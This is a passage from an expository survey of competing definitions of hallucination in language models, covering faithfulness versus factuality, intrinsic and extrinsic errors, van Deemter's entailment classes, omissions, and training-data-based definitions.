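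| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not hallucinated | 1,921 | 67.69% |
| Hallucinated but factual | 441 | 15.54% |
| Hallucinated and non-factual | 421 | 14.83% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.94% |

In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", but the summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and they help a reader who doesn't know who he is.

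Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual. The share is 51% (441 of 862) if one leaves out the 55 misrepresentations, as they did in their experiments, and 48% if one includes them. The true share may be higher, because they counted an entity as non-factual whenever a search could neither prove nor disprove it. "About half" is a fair summary, but only for entities and for one model. The study did not separately cover additions that are wrong about what somebody did.

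The study also shows that automatic checks can determine a lot about faithfulness from the source alone but need other evidence to judge factuality. Checking whether an entity's words appeared in the article identified hallucinated entities with 92.93% accuracy, almost matching the study's own classifier (93.09%). For factuality, the same word matching reached only 81.25%, against 90.95% for the classifier, which also used the probabilities that language models assigned to the entity with and without the article.

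Maynez and colleagues argue that hallucinations are acceptable if they improve a summary and leave it factual, given the document and background knowledge. Cao and colleagues agree that such additions can be useful. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark covering several tasks, is stricter and counts an unfaithful statement in a summary as hallucinated "even if factually correct".

The two sides could agree about every entity in the table and still disagree about which to count as hallucinations, because they want different things from a summary. A newspaper reader probably benefits from Juncker's title. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes needs to know what the notes contain, and even a correct guess about the patient's medication would misrepresent them. Another reason for caution is that BART's additions were false about as often as true, and a reader with only the article could not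 tell which were which. Cao and colleagues labelled faithfulness and factuality separately, which lets each user decide which additions to count.

There is much less reason to count true additions as hallucinations when the reference is only a short answer to a question. Valjakka and colleagues had three small models each answer 300 questions. A human annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, marking an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference answer or made a specific false claim. Answers could include extra details if they were true.

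The team then had language models label the same answers. When told to judge faithfulness to the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator considered correct. When told to judge factual correctness instead, it wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 28 even under the faithfulness instructions, so the two models evidently interpreted the same wording differently.

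True elaborations explain much of the excess. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the added material from answers, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness instructions fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They object to benchmarks that use faithfulness while claiming to measure whether answers are true, but not to faithfulness as a standard for summaries. The distinction matters because a reference of a few words can support very little.

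### Instructions, conversation and logic

Some researchers found the older definition too narrow once people began using general chatbots. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that most of these models' hallucinations are factual errors because the models answer open questions, and that users also expect them to follow instructions. The survey therefore divides hallucination into two main types.

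Factuality hallucination includes contradictions of known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and fabrications that nobody can verify, such as the claim that construction of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction.

Their scheme divides faithfulness hallucination into three subtypes. In an example of instruction inconsistency, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question instead, saying that the capital is Paris. In an example of context inconsistency, a summary moves the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to the mountains of central Africa. In an example of logical inconsistency, a model correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3.

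This broadens faithfulness considerably. "The capital of France is Paris" is true and contradicts nothing in the prompt, but it is not the requested translation. The algebra mistake conflicts with the model's previous line, not with anything the user supplied. The reply about the British Invasion, which counted as attributable under AIS, would probably be a faithfulness hallucination here because it ignored the question. The two main types also overlap, since the answer x = 3 is both false and inconsistent.

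Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, use three types instead, according to what the output conflicts with. The schemes correspond roughly as follows:

| Problem | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user's instruction | Faithfulness (instruction) | Input-conflicting |
| Departs from a document the user supplied | Faithfulness (context) | Input-conflicting |
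| Contradicts the model's own earlier text | Faithfulness (logical) | Context-conflicting |
| Contradicts known facts | Factuality (contradiction) | Fact-conflicting |
| Cannot be verified against world knowledge | Factuality (fabrication) | Fact-conflicting |

Zhang and colleagues illustrate context-conflicting hallucination with an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, that first calls him Adam Silver and later Stern, the name of his predecessor. Their example of fact-conflicting hallucination gives the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal.

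The word "conflicting" only loosely describes the other two types, input-conflicting and fact-conflicting hallucination. Zhang and colleagues gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. They call this answer input-conflicting, although it is unsupported by the paragraphs and doesn't contradict them. They also classify all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting so that they have a clear rule. They acknowledge that others disagree and that some unverifiable content, such as an idea for a research paper, is harmless.

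The word "context" is also used inconsistently. It means the user's material in one scheme and the model's earlier output in the other, proposed by Zhang and colleagues. *OnionEval* (2025) follows Zhang and colleagues' meaning. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) adopts their three types but describes a context-conflicting hallucination as one that contradicts information from the user, so the same label now covers different errors.

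Recent surveys commonly use the division by Huang and colleagues, including *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Alansari and Luqman (2025) also use it in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, but one of their examples shows how easily the types can be confused. A passage states that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and a model answers that the painting dates from the 17th century. They classify this as context inconsistency, but the passage gives no date, so the answer conflicts with it only for a reader who knows that Leonardo was dead by then.

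Research on summarization still mostly uses the older meaning of "faithfulness", so the term has two uses. For Ding and colleagues, it is a relation between a sentence and a document. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has no document. Its annotators record a faithfulness hallucination when the model misinterprets the question, and a factual hallucination when the answer contradicts verified knowledge. If the main answer is right but some details are wrong, they label it "no hallucination" and mark the faulty words separately. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators would have called the same answer hallucinated, because under their rule one false detail is enough.

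## Intrinsic and extrinsic errors relative to a source

The most common definition divides unfaithful output into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. An older definition uses the same two terms but divides errors differently, and many papers treat the two definitions as the same.

### Two definitions with the same names

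The older definition, by Maynez and colleagues, classifies hallucinations by where their content comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the source document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds information from outside it.

The main example in "On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (Maynez et al., 2020) is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and whose likely rival was Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This hallucination is intrinsic because it combines Khan and the office of mayor, which are both in the article, into a claim the article doesn't support. Another system called the winner "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. A third system correctly gave the year of the election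 as 2016, but this is also extrinsic because the article doesn't mention the year.

The most common definition, by Ji and colleagues, classifies errors by their logical relation to the source instead of their origin. They present it as the categorization used in earlier papers, including the one by Maynez and colleagues, and don't mention any change.

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), an earlier survey, had already merged the definition by origin with the definition by contradiction. It defines an intrinsic error as a fact that contradicts the source and an extrinsic error as one that is neutral to it, and it equates intrinsic errors with the intrinsic hallucination of Maynez and colleagues. It illustrates intrinsic errors with the source "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football" and the output "Jenny likes playing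 football". The output scrambles material from the source, so it is intrinsic by origin. But Jenny may like both, so the output doesn't contradict the source and is extrinsic by the survey's own definition.

### The Ebola example

The definitions also give different results for the example that Ji and colleagues use to explain theirs. The source is a passage from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). In it, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014, and a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started. Ji and colleagues count a summary's claim that the Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021 as an intrinsic error, and a claim that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine as an extrinsic one.

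The year 2021 contradicts the passage, which makes it intrinsic by logic. It also appears nowhere in the passage, which makes it extrinsic by origin. Pagnoni and colleagues had used a different wrong year, 2014. That year does appear in the passage, as the date of the outbreak, so both definitions would classify the mistake as intrinsic. Crossing the two definitions gives four cases:

| | Contradicts the source | The source leaves it open |
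|---|---|---|
| Reuses material from the source | Ebola approval in 2014: intrinsic under both | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan": intrinsic by origin, extrinsic by logic |
| Brings in new material | Ebola approval in 2021: extrinsic by origin, intrinsic by logic | Chinese vaccine trials: extrinsic under both |

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same passage to teach annotators how to insert errors into correct summaries, but it applies the test of origin. In one example, the inserted error is that the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. This contradicts the passage, but *BUMP* labels it extrinsic because the passage doesn't mention a rejection. The two groups therefore classified direct contradictions of the same passage in opposite ways.

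The examples in the survey by Ji and colleagues don't all follow one rule either. In a dialogue example, a background sentence names the tennis players Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the system replies that it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. They label this error intrinsic. The reply recombines two names from the source, but nothing in the source rules out a player called Roger Nadal.

Both tests also require judgment. In a translation example from Ji and colleagues, the Chinese original means that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, and the output is "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." They label the error intrinsic, but the two sentences conflict only if the checker assumes that "Jerry" stands for Michael, as someone comparing a translation with its original probably would.

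The test of origin is difficult to apply because it requires deciding what counts as being in the source. Ma and colleagues include implicit mentions. In one of their cases, an annotator changed the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million, and the error counts as intrinsic because the article mentions 250 kilograms of cocaine. In a long article, a wrong number may match another number by coincidence. Annotators who had to write an extrinsic error often chose a word that turned out to be in the article.

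The choice of definition affects conclusions about which errors are hard to catch. Ma and colleagues tested twelve automatic measures and found that all of them did badly on intrinsic errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), which defines intrinsic errors as contradictions, describes them as often easier to detect than extrinsic ones. These findings could both be right, because an error made from the source's own words looks much like the source, whereas a contradiction is something definite that an entailment checker can find.

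The definitions also suit different purposes. Maynez and colleagues wanted to know why systems fail, and suspected that intrinsic hallucinations come from processing the document poorly and extrinsic ones from generating text as if there were no document. Contradiction is more useful for checking a finished summary, because a reader can identify a conflict using the source alone. The test of origin is indirect even for diagnosis, since annotators see only the words and have to guess where the system got them.

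Later papers mix the definitions. In their audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues define the distinction by origin in their history of the term and by contradiction in their table of attributes. The term may therefore have different meanings in two papers that the audit codes as "intrinsic". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits the distinction to Ji and colleagues alone. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) combines the definitions by requiring an extrinsic error to use words from outside the source and to be impossible to verify from it.

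In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024), annotators chose between two options, which the researchers converted into intrinsic errors (misrepresented terms from the source) and extrinsic errors (information not found in the source). The researchers then subdivided the extrinsic errors by whether an internet search confirmed the information. An annotator could reasonably choose either option for the Ebola summary, because it misrepresents the approval by giving a year that isn't in the source.

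### The 2020 study of news summaries

Maynez and colleagues used their definition to study summaries by four systems of the time. They picked 500 articles at random from XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the journalist's introductory sentence serves as the summary. For each article, they took that sentence and a one-sentence summary from each system, making 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators read every pair, marked any words the article didn't support, and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. The table below gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators gave the same label to at least one word.

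| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy words) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S (Transformer without pretraining) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S (Transformer pretrained on other text) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

Some summaries contain both types, so the last column is smaller than the sum of the other two. Requiring all three annotators to agree lowers the percentages. The team later checked whether hallucinated summaries were true, using 1,869 summaries with at least one marked hallucination. That is 93% of the systems' 2,000 summaries, well above any rate in the table, so this count evidently didn't require all three annotators to agree.

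The journalists' sentences had the highest rate of extrinsic hallucination because they often contain facts that the article doesn't repeat, as do the human-written summaries that Rashkin and colleagues examined. The systems learned from about 204,000 of the journalists' sentences, so the high extrinsic rates reflect this collection of articles as well as the systems.

The intrinsic rates separate the systems from the journalists much better, but some of the journalists' 7.4% are not mistakes. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, "President Obama" counts as an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true. If intrinsic errors are instead defined as contradicting the source, they can be true only if the source is wrong.

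The study found that only 7.8% of BertS2S's summaries, or about one in nine of its hallucinated ones, were unfaithful but factual. Cao and colleagues later found that about half of hallucinated entities were factual, but they judged each name or number separately, whereas the earlier study counted a whole summary as false if it contained a single false detail.

The study gives only a rough idea of how the results would look under the definition by contradiction. Maynez and colleagues' automatic entailment classifier classified 20.0% of the journalists' summaries as contradicting their articles, nearly three times the 7.4% with intrinsic hallucinations. Some of the gap could come from new material that contradicts the article, as in the Ebola example, but classifier error probably explains much of it. The researchers had trained the classifier on pairs of single sentences, and it classified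 41.8% of BertS2S's summaries as entailed, while the annotators found only 26.9% faithful.

In the 2020 study, about 73% of the passages that annotators marked in the four systems' summaries were extrinsic. *HALoGEN*, which also used the definition by origin, later examined 100 unfaithful statements from the better summarizers among 14 models, up to GPT-4, and classified 17% as extrinsic and 83% as intrinsic. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors. The two studies differ too much in their samples and units to measure a trend, but the 2020 result clearly does not hold for summarizers in general.

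### Van Deemter's logical classes

Even if everyone adopted the definition by contradiction, it would leave out some errors and merge others. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, shows this with a data-to-text system whose job is to express everything in a record:

Type(x) = Restaurant ∧ Food(x) = Italian ∧ Price(x) = Low

Here x is a particular restaurant and ∧ means "and". A correct output is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant."

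For systems of this kind, Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, check entailment in both directions. If the record doesn't entail the text, the text contains a hallucination. If the text doesn't entail the record, the text omits something. Van Deemter compares their scheme with that of Ji and colleagues on four faulty outputs:

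| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Omission | No category |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic |

Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the same result for "veggie restaurant", which may be true, and "affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts the record. Ji and colleagues' scheme separates those two but has no category for the omission. It also gives the same label to a text that adds "veggie" to a complete and correct description and to a text that replaces the description with "veggie". Only the first text tells a customer anything in the record, namely that the food is Italian and cheap.

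Van Deemter combines the two schemes by asking whether the source entails the output, whether the output entails the source and, if neither entails the other, whether the source rules the output out. The answers define five classes, written with S for the source, y for the output, ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not". The last column applies the classes to a weather record that gives the temperature as above 22 °C.

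| Class | Condition | Restaurant | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | S ⊨ y and y ⊨ S | Affordable Italian | Above 22 |
| Too weak | S ⊨ y but y ⊭ S | Italian | Above 21 |
| Too strong | S ⊭ y but y ⊨ S | Affordable veggie Italian | Above 23 |
| Independent | S ⊭ y, y ⊭ S and S ⊭ ¬y | Veggie | Below 25 |
| Contradictory | S ⊭ y, y ⊭ S and S ⊨ ¬y | Affordable Norwegian | Below 22 |

The temperature examples show the difference between adding and replacing more clearly. Ji and colleagues would presumably call both "above 23" and "below 25" extrinsic, because either could be true. But if the real temperature is 22.5 degrees, "above 23" is only slightly wrong, and the reader still learns that the day is warmer than 22. "Below 25" is true that day, but it would also be true in freezing weather.

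It can also be hard to mark the exact words at fault when the error is in a number. Changing 22 to 21 loses information and changing it to 23 adds some, although each change affects only one digit. Thomson and Reiter's error scheme, which van Deemter also discusses, would label all four wrong temperatures as incorrect numbers, including "above 21", which is true whenever the record is true.

Van Deemter gives tautologies and self-contradictions their own subclasses. A tautology such as "x is Italian or not" follows from any source, so it counts as too weak. It would pass every test for unsupported claims but give the reader no information. A self-contradiction such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant" counts as too strong, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including the source. That classification is correct but unhelpful, so van Deemter separates self-contradictions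 from ordinary additions.

Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on assumptions about the record as well as on logic. A real restaurant could serve both Italian and Norwegian food, so "Norwegian" contradicts this record only because its format allows a single value for food.

These categories also apply to whole outputs, so checking claims one at a time misses some of the differences between them. For the Alder Street clinic, "It opened in 2015 and has four doctors and a pharmacy" is too strong, while "It has four doctors and a pharmacy" is independent of the record because it also leaves out the year. A checker that splits both texts into claims finds the same unsupported claim in each, that the clinic has a pharmacy. To tell the texts apart, it would also have to look for facts in the record that the text omits.

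### Omissions

Researchers disagree about whether omission counts as hallucination. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, instructed annotators not to mark "undergeneration", such as the output "I can't do it alone" when the reference text continues "You have to help me." *HAD* (2025) includes "Information Omission" in its taxonomy of hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines intrinsic hallucination as contradiction but also includes omitting crucial details when this misrepresents the document.

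*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a paper on mental health chatbots, instructs a language model to score hallucinations and omissions on separate scales from 1 to 10. Separate scores are useful because a system can reduce one error by committing more of the other. For example, a summarizer that copied one safe sentence from every article would never hallucinate, but its summaries would omit too much to be of much use.

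Leaving out a word can make a claim stronger. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which uses a language model to judge summaries of financial texts, lists "Omission of Qualifiers" as a type of hallucination. If a report states that a company will probably close a factory and the summary drops "probably", the summary makes a stronger claim than the report. In van Deemter's terms the summary is too strong, so the error belongs with the additions.

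Errors of this kind seem to be fairly rare. *HALoGEN* also examined 100 hallucinated statements in texts that models had simplified. It found that 49% involved an insertion, 49% a substitution and only 7% a deletion that introduced an unsupported fact, with some statements involving more than one of these. The sample contained only hallucinated statements, so it doesn't show how often the models simply left something out.

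An omission can also mislead when every word of the text is true. In van Deemter's example, a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, and listeners infer that there won't be one. He analyses this with a logic of beliefs and intentions, drawing on work by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig. The forecaster withholds information if there will be a hurricane, the forecaster doesn't communicate this, and the listener believes that the forecaster would communicate it if it were true.

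A half-truth works similarly. For example, someone boasts of having a permanent job without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. The statement is true, but the listener draws a false conclusion from it. An entailment test on the source and the output can't detect either problem, because both depend on what the audience expects.

### Limits of the classes

Van Deemter acknowledges that his analysis does not account for topic, the amount of information, or how much an error matters. It puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant" because both are independent of the record. It classes both "x is a Norwegian restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" as contradictory, although the first also leaves out the price. In treatment advice for doctors, a further scheme would have to separate medically significant errors from harmless ones.

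Metaphor and vague wording also complicate this distinction, as they do any test of entailment. If a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" is read literally, the weather record neither entails nor contradicts it. It's unclear whether a temperature above 22 degrees entails "It's a warm day."

In a pilot study with commercial advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues found gratuitous praise such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The source doesn't entail that, but they encouraged annotators to accept it because a customer who complained would struggle to prove it false in court. Van Deemter acknowledges that this changes the question from whether the output follows from the source to whether it is likely to be true. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) is stricter and treats promotional wording and descriptions of ambience as unsupported content, in a category separate from invented facts. This rule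 would count much of the ordinary sales language in generated advertisements as hallucination.

The largest limit is that the full set of classes applies only when the output should express everything in the source, as when a system turns a short record into a sentence or, roughly, in translation. A summary should follow from its document, but the document shouldn't follow from the summary, because a summary is meant to leave things out. Almost every good summary is therefore "too weak", and a checker needs another way to decide which omissions matter. The same is true of image captions.

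When a model answers an open question or writes an essay, there may be no source for the output to express. Van Deemter suggests judging such an output by whether it is true and informative enough. *HalluLens* (2025) keeps the word "extrinsic" but redefines it as inconsistency with the training data.

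## Intrinsic and extrinsic errors when there is no source text

Under the most common definition, an intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Alder Street clinic opened, without supplying the clinic's record. The chatbot has only what it learned in training, so there is no source for its answer to contradict. Any answer it gives, including the correct one, is therefore extrinsic.

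Without a source text, researchers who wanted to keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for chatbots had to check answers against something else. They chose different references, so "extrinsic" now has several meanings.

### Rival meanings of "extrinsic"

One recent definition comes from Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, a benchmark that tests whether models invent Persian idioms and proverbs. It differs from three others in what it checks the output against:

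| Work | Extrinsic output... |
|---|---|
| Alansari and Luqman | "cannot be verified against the source" |
| *HalluLens* | is "not consistent with the training data" |
| *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* | introduces things that "do not exist in reality" |
| Hosseini and colleagues | is "unsupported by known facts" |

Alansari and Luqman illustrate their definition with a user who asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They label the answer "Charles Dickens" intrinsic because it contradicts the "ground truth", which the chatbot never saw. If the chatbot names Jane Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, they label the addition extrinsic because the ground truth doesn't include it. Whether the date is extrinsic therefore depends on how much detail someone put in the ground truth, the same weakness that Valjakka and colleagues found in short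 reference answers. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, the Dickens answer would be extrinsic because nothing in the user's question contradicts it.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* calls output extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data, the input can neither support nor refute it, and it introduces things that don't exist. Its example, a "Parisian Tiger" hunted to extinction in 1885, probably meets all three conditions. A false rumour repeated on thousands of websites would fail the first, because it is consistent with the training data.

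Hosseini and colleagues judge hallucination against the conventions of a language. They asked models for the Persian idiom for people who consider themselves superior, and one model produced an expression meaning "a mouse in a haystack", which no Persian speaker uses. Two native speakers reviewed the outputs because ordinary fact-checking can't reliably settle such cases. The label depended on whether the expression exists, so a real idiom with the wrong meaning was labelled incorrect instead of hallucinated.

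Other researchers avoid the word "extrinsic". *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) follows Zhang and colleagues in using "fact-conflicting" for statements that contradict "established world knowledge". This definition makes clear what a statement is compared with, at least for claims that someone can check.

### Training data as the reference

*HalluLens*, by Bang, Ji and colleagues, presents its definitions as an update, for large language models, of the categories in the survey by Ji and colleagues. Three people worked on both papers. *HalluLens* defines intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data. It criticizes later surveys for treating factual error as a kind of hallucination.

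Bang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the latest Summer Olympics in December 2024. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. The answer is out of date, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with what the model learned. They call this a failure of factuality, not a hallucination.

They also exempt any claim that some part of the training data supports, even if other parts contradict it. Suppose the clerk's record, which wrongly gives the opening year as 2015, was the only text about the Alder Street clinic in a chatbot's training data. The chatbot would then be hallucinating if it gave the correct year, 2012, but not if it repeated 2015.

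One practical argument for this distinction is that the two failures have different remedies. Training a model to decline when it lacks information can reduce hallucination, but it doesn't teach the model new facts. Supplying newer documents can correct an outdated answer. Someone who counts hallucinations and outdated answers together can't tell which remedy is working.

The benchmark's main test of short answers uses 5,000 questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages. The team generates new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train on them. It assumes that the tested models learned from Wikipedia. Another model then marks each answer as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinations.

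Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate of the 13 models tested, 26.84% of the questions it tried to answer, but it refused 56.77% of all questions. GPT-4o refused only 4.13% and hallucinated on 45.15% of the rest. Out of all questions, Llama hallucinated on about 12% and answered 31.62% correctly, while GPT-4o hallucinated on about 43% and answered 52.59% correctly.

The scoring doesn't quite match the definition, because it compares each answer with one drawn from a single section of a Wikipedia page and would penalize an answer that another page in the training data supports. In practice, the test measures factual accuracy on questions whose answers the model has probably seen. The test is still useful because it largely excludes errors caused by missing or outdated information.

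In another test, Bang and colleagues asked models about invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. They checked the made-up names against databases or a web search. Mistral-7B treated 94.74% of the invented species and medicines as real, compared with 11.48% for Llama-3.1-405B. A name that appears nowhere on the web is probably absent from the training data, so this test depends less on guesses about what that data contains. But a description of a nonexistent shop is also factually wrong, so this test can't separate hallucination from factual error either.

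### Errors sorted by their likely origin

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues use training data differently in *HALoGEN*. They define a hallucination as a generated fact that doesn't align with established world knowledge or the provided context. Only after identifying the errors do they search training data for possible explanations, using three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
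- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the data, or the model took a fact out of context.
- Type C: the data contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one.

An error can belong to both A and B. For example, a model that states that Barack Obama was born in Kenya may have been trained on both accurate news reports and conspiracy websites.

Under the rule in *HalluLens*, a Type B error that repeats a falsehood from the training data isn't a hallucination. The two benchmarks could therefore count the same output differently, even when it is clear that the output is false and where it came from.

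Ravichander and colleagues searched for the origins of errors in three tasks that had no source text:

| Error | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importing a Python package that doesn't exist | The package name in a training corpus | Found for 38% to 72% of names, depending on the model |
| Giving a US senator the wrong college | A Wikipedia article with the correct college | Commonly present for Llama models |
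| Describing a meeting between people whose lives never overlapped | Both names in one document | Rarely found |

Many of the package names that matched the training data were legitimate where they appeared. Some belonged to a local file within one project, to a package that had since become obsolete, or to a program in another language. The data contained these names but didn't support the claim that a user could install the packages. Because a search for words can't establish whether the training data support a claim, the matches are weaker evidence than they seem that models often repeat mistakes from that data.

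### Checking data that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't apply a training-data definition directly to most commercial models, because the companies don't publish the data. Of the eight models in the package study, only OLMo had a public record of its training data. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues substituted public collections of web text, using C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

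They found 13 of 25 package names that GPT-4 invented in OpenWebText. The other 12 may still have been in GPT-4's actual training data, and a match doesn't prove that the model learned the name there. They acknowledge these limits and add that the data may imply a fact without containing the words they searched for.

This uncertainty matters more for *HalluLens* than for *HALoGEN*. If researchers are wrong about what GPT-4 read, *HALoGEN* gives the wrong explanation for an error, but the output is still wrong. Under the *HalluLens* definition, the researchers' mistake could change whether the output is a hallucination at all. *HalluLens* argues that a reference is easier to define for hallucination than for factuality because it can be internal to the model, but an internal reference is harder for outsiders to inspect.

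Nobody can verify from outside whether a model holds a piece of knowledge, so Kim and colleagues propose testing its behaviour instead. After a wrong answer, they repeat the question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the correct answer without extra hints, they treat the knowledge as accessible. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agree well with those based on all 30.

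The test doesn't require access to the training data, but it doesn't show whether that data contained the fact. A model that fails every time may never have been trained on the fact, or may have stored it in a form that no tested prompt retrieves. A correct answer may be a lucky guess. For questions that the models could sometimes answer, a Gemma model was typically correct on only 17% of paraphrases and a Llama model on 13%. The test also can't show whether a false answer came from a false document.

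### Every mismatch as a hallucination

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, avoid the choice between training data and real-world facts by assuming a ground-truth function f. For each input s, f(s) is the only correct output. A model h goes through states h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on as it trains on more examples. It hallucinates with respect to f if

for every state hᵢ there is an input s such that hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

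In this limiting case, any departure from the correct output is a hallucination, including a wrong sum or an omission. If f gives "2012" as the clinic's opening year, "It opened in 2012" is also a hallucination because it is a different string.

Xu and colleagues use this definition to prove that no computable model can avoid hallucination for every possible f. They list all the states of the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all the inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then choose f so that f(s₀) differs from the output of h₀ on s₀, f(s₁) differs from the output of h₁ on s₁, and so on, which makes every state wrong on at least one input.

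If we instead choose each f(sᵢ) to differ from the outputs of all the states from h₀ to hᵢ, every state is wrong infinitely often. For example, h₅ is wrong on s₅ and every later input.

The proof constructs f to differ from the models' outputs, so it doesn't show that f resembles the questions people ask. Xu and colleagues do identify some real tasks that particular models can't do. For example, a model whose running time grows only polynomially can't list all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet once n is large enough. The definition covers both failing to finish such a list and inventing a court case, though these are different problems.

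Abstention also counts as hallucination under Xu and colleagues' formula, because "I don't know" differs from f(s) unless those words happen to be the correct output. This contradicts their remark that a model that never answers will never hallucinate.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) uses a set of acceptable outputs for each input instead of a single correct one. The set could include an abstention. The paper still proves that, in the worst case, every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. The error rate can nevertheless be very low. Suppose users send input sᵢ with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, and a model is right only on the inputs before s₂₀. The inputs it gets wrong then make up only about one query in a million.

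### The unified definition

Liu and colleagues want one definition of hallucination that covers summaries, open questions and agents without including every wrong answer. They judge each claim true, false or unknown against a reference world model, and one false claim makes the output a hallucination. The reference world can be a document, a database or a game, and it includes past instructions and events as well as the rules that connect them. A conflict policy settles disagreements between sources, and a view function determines how much of the world the language model can access.

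The definition works without a source text. In one example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a model answers Haruki Murakami. The model has no access to the official records, so its view is empty, but the answer is still false because those records list Jon Fosse as the winner.

Their summarization example uses an article in which TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and its chief executive, Jane Smith, blames supply chain disruptions. The summary gives the correct revenue but states that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. The reference world is the article, which the model receives in full, and outside knowledge may not override it.

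Liu and colleagues mark the revenue claim true and the other two false. The claim about expectations plainly contradicts the article. The claim about Smith is less clear, because an executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company. It is false only because the example stipulates that the article is complete, and otherwise it should be marked "unknown".

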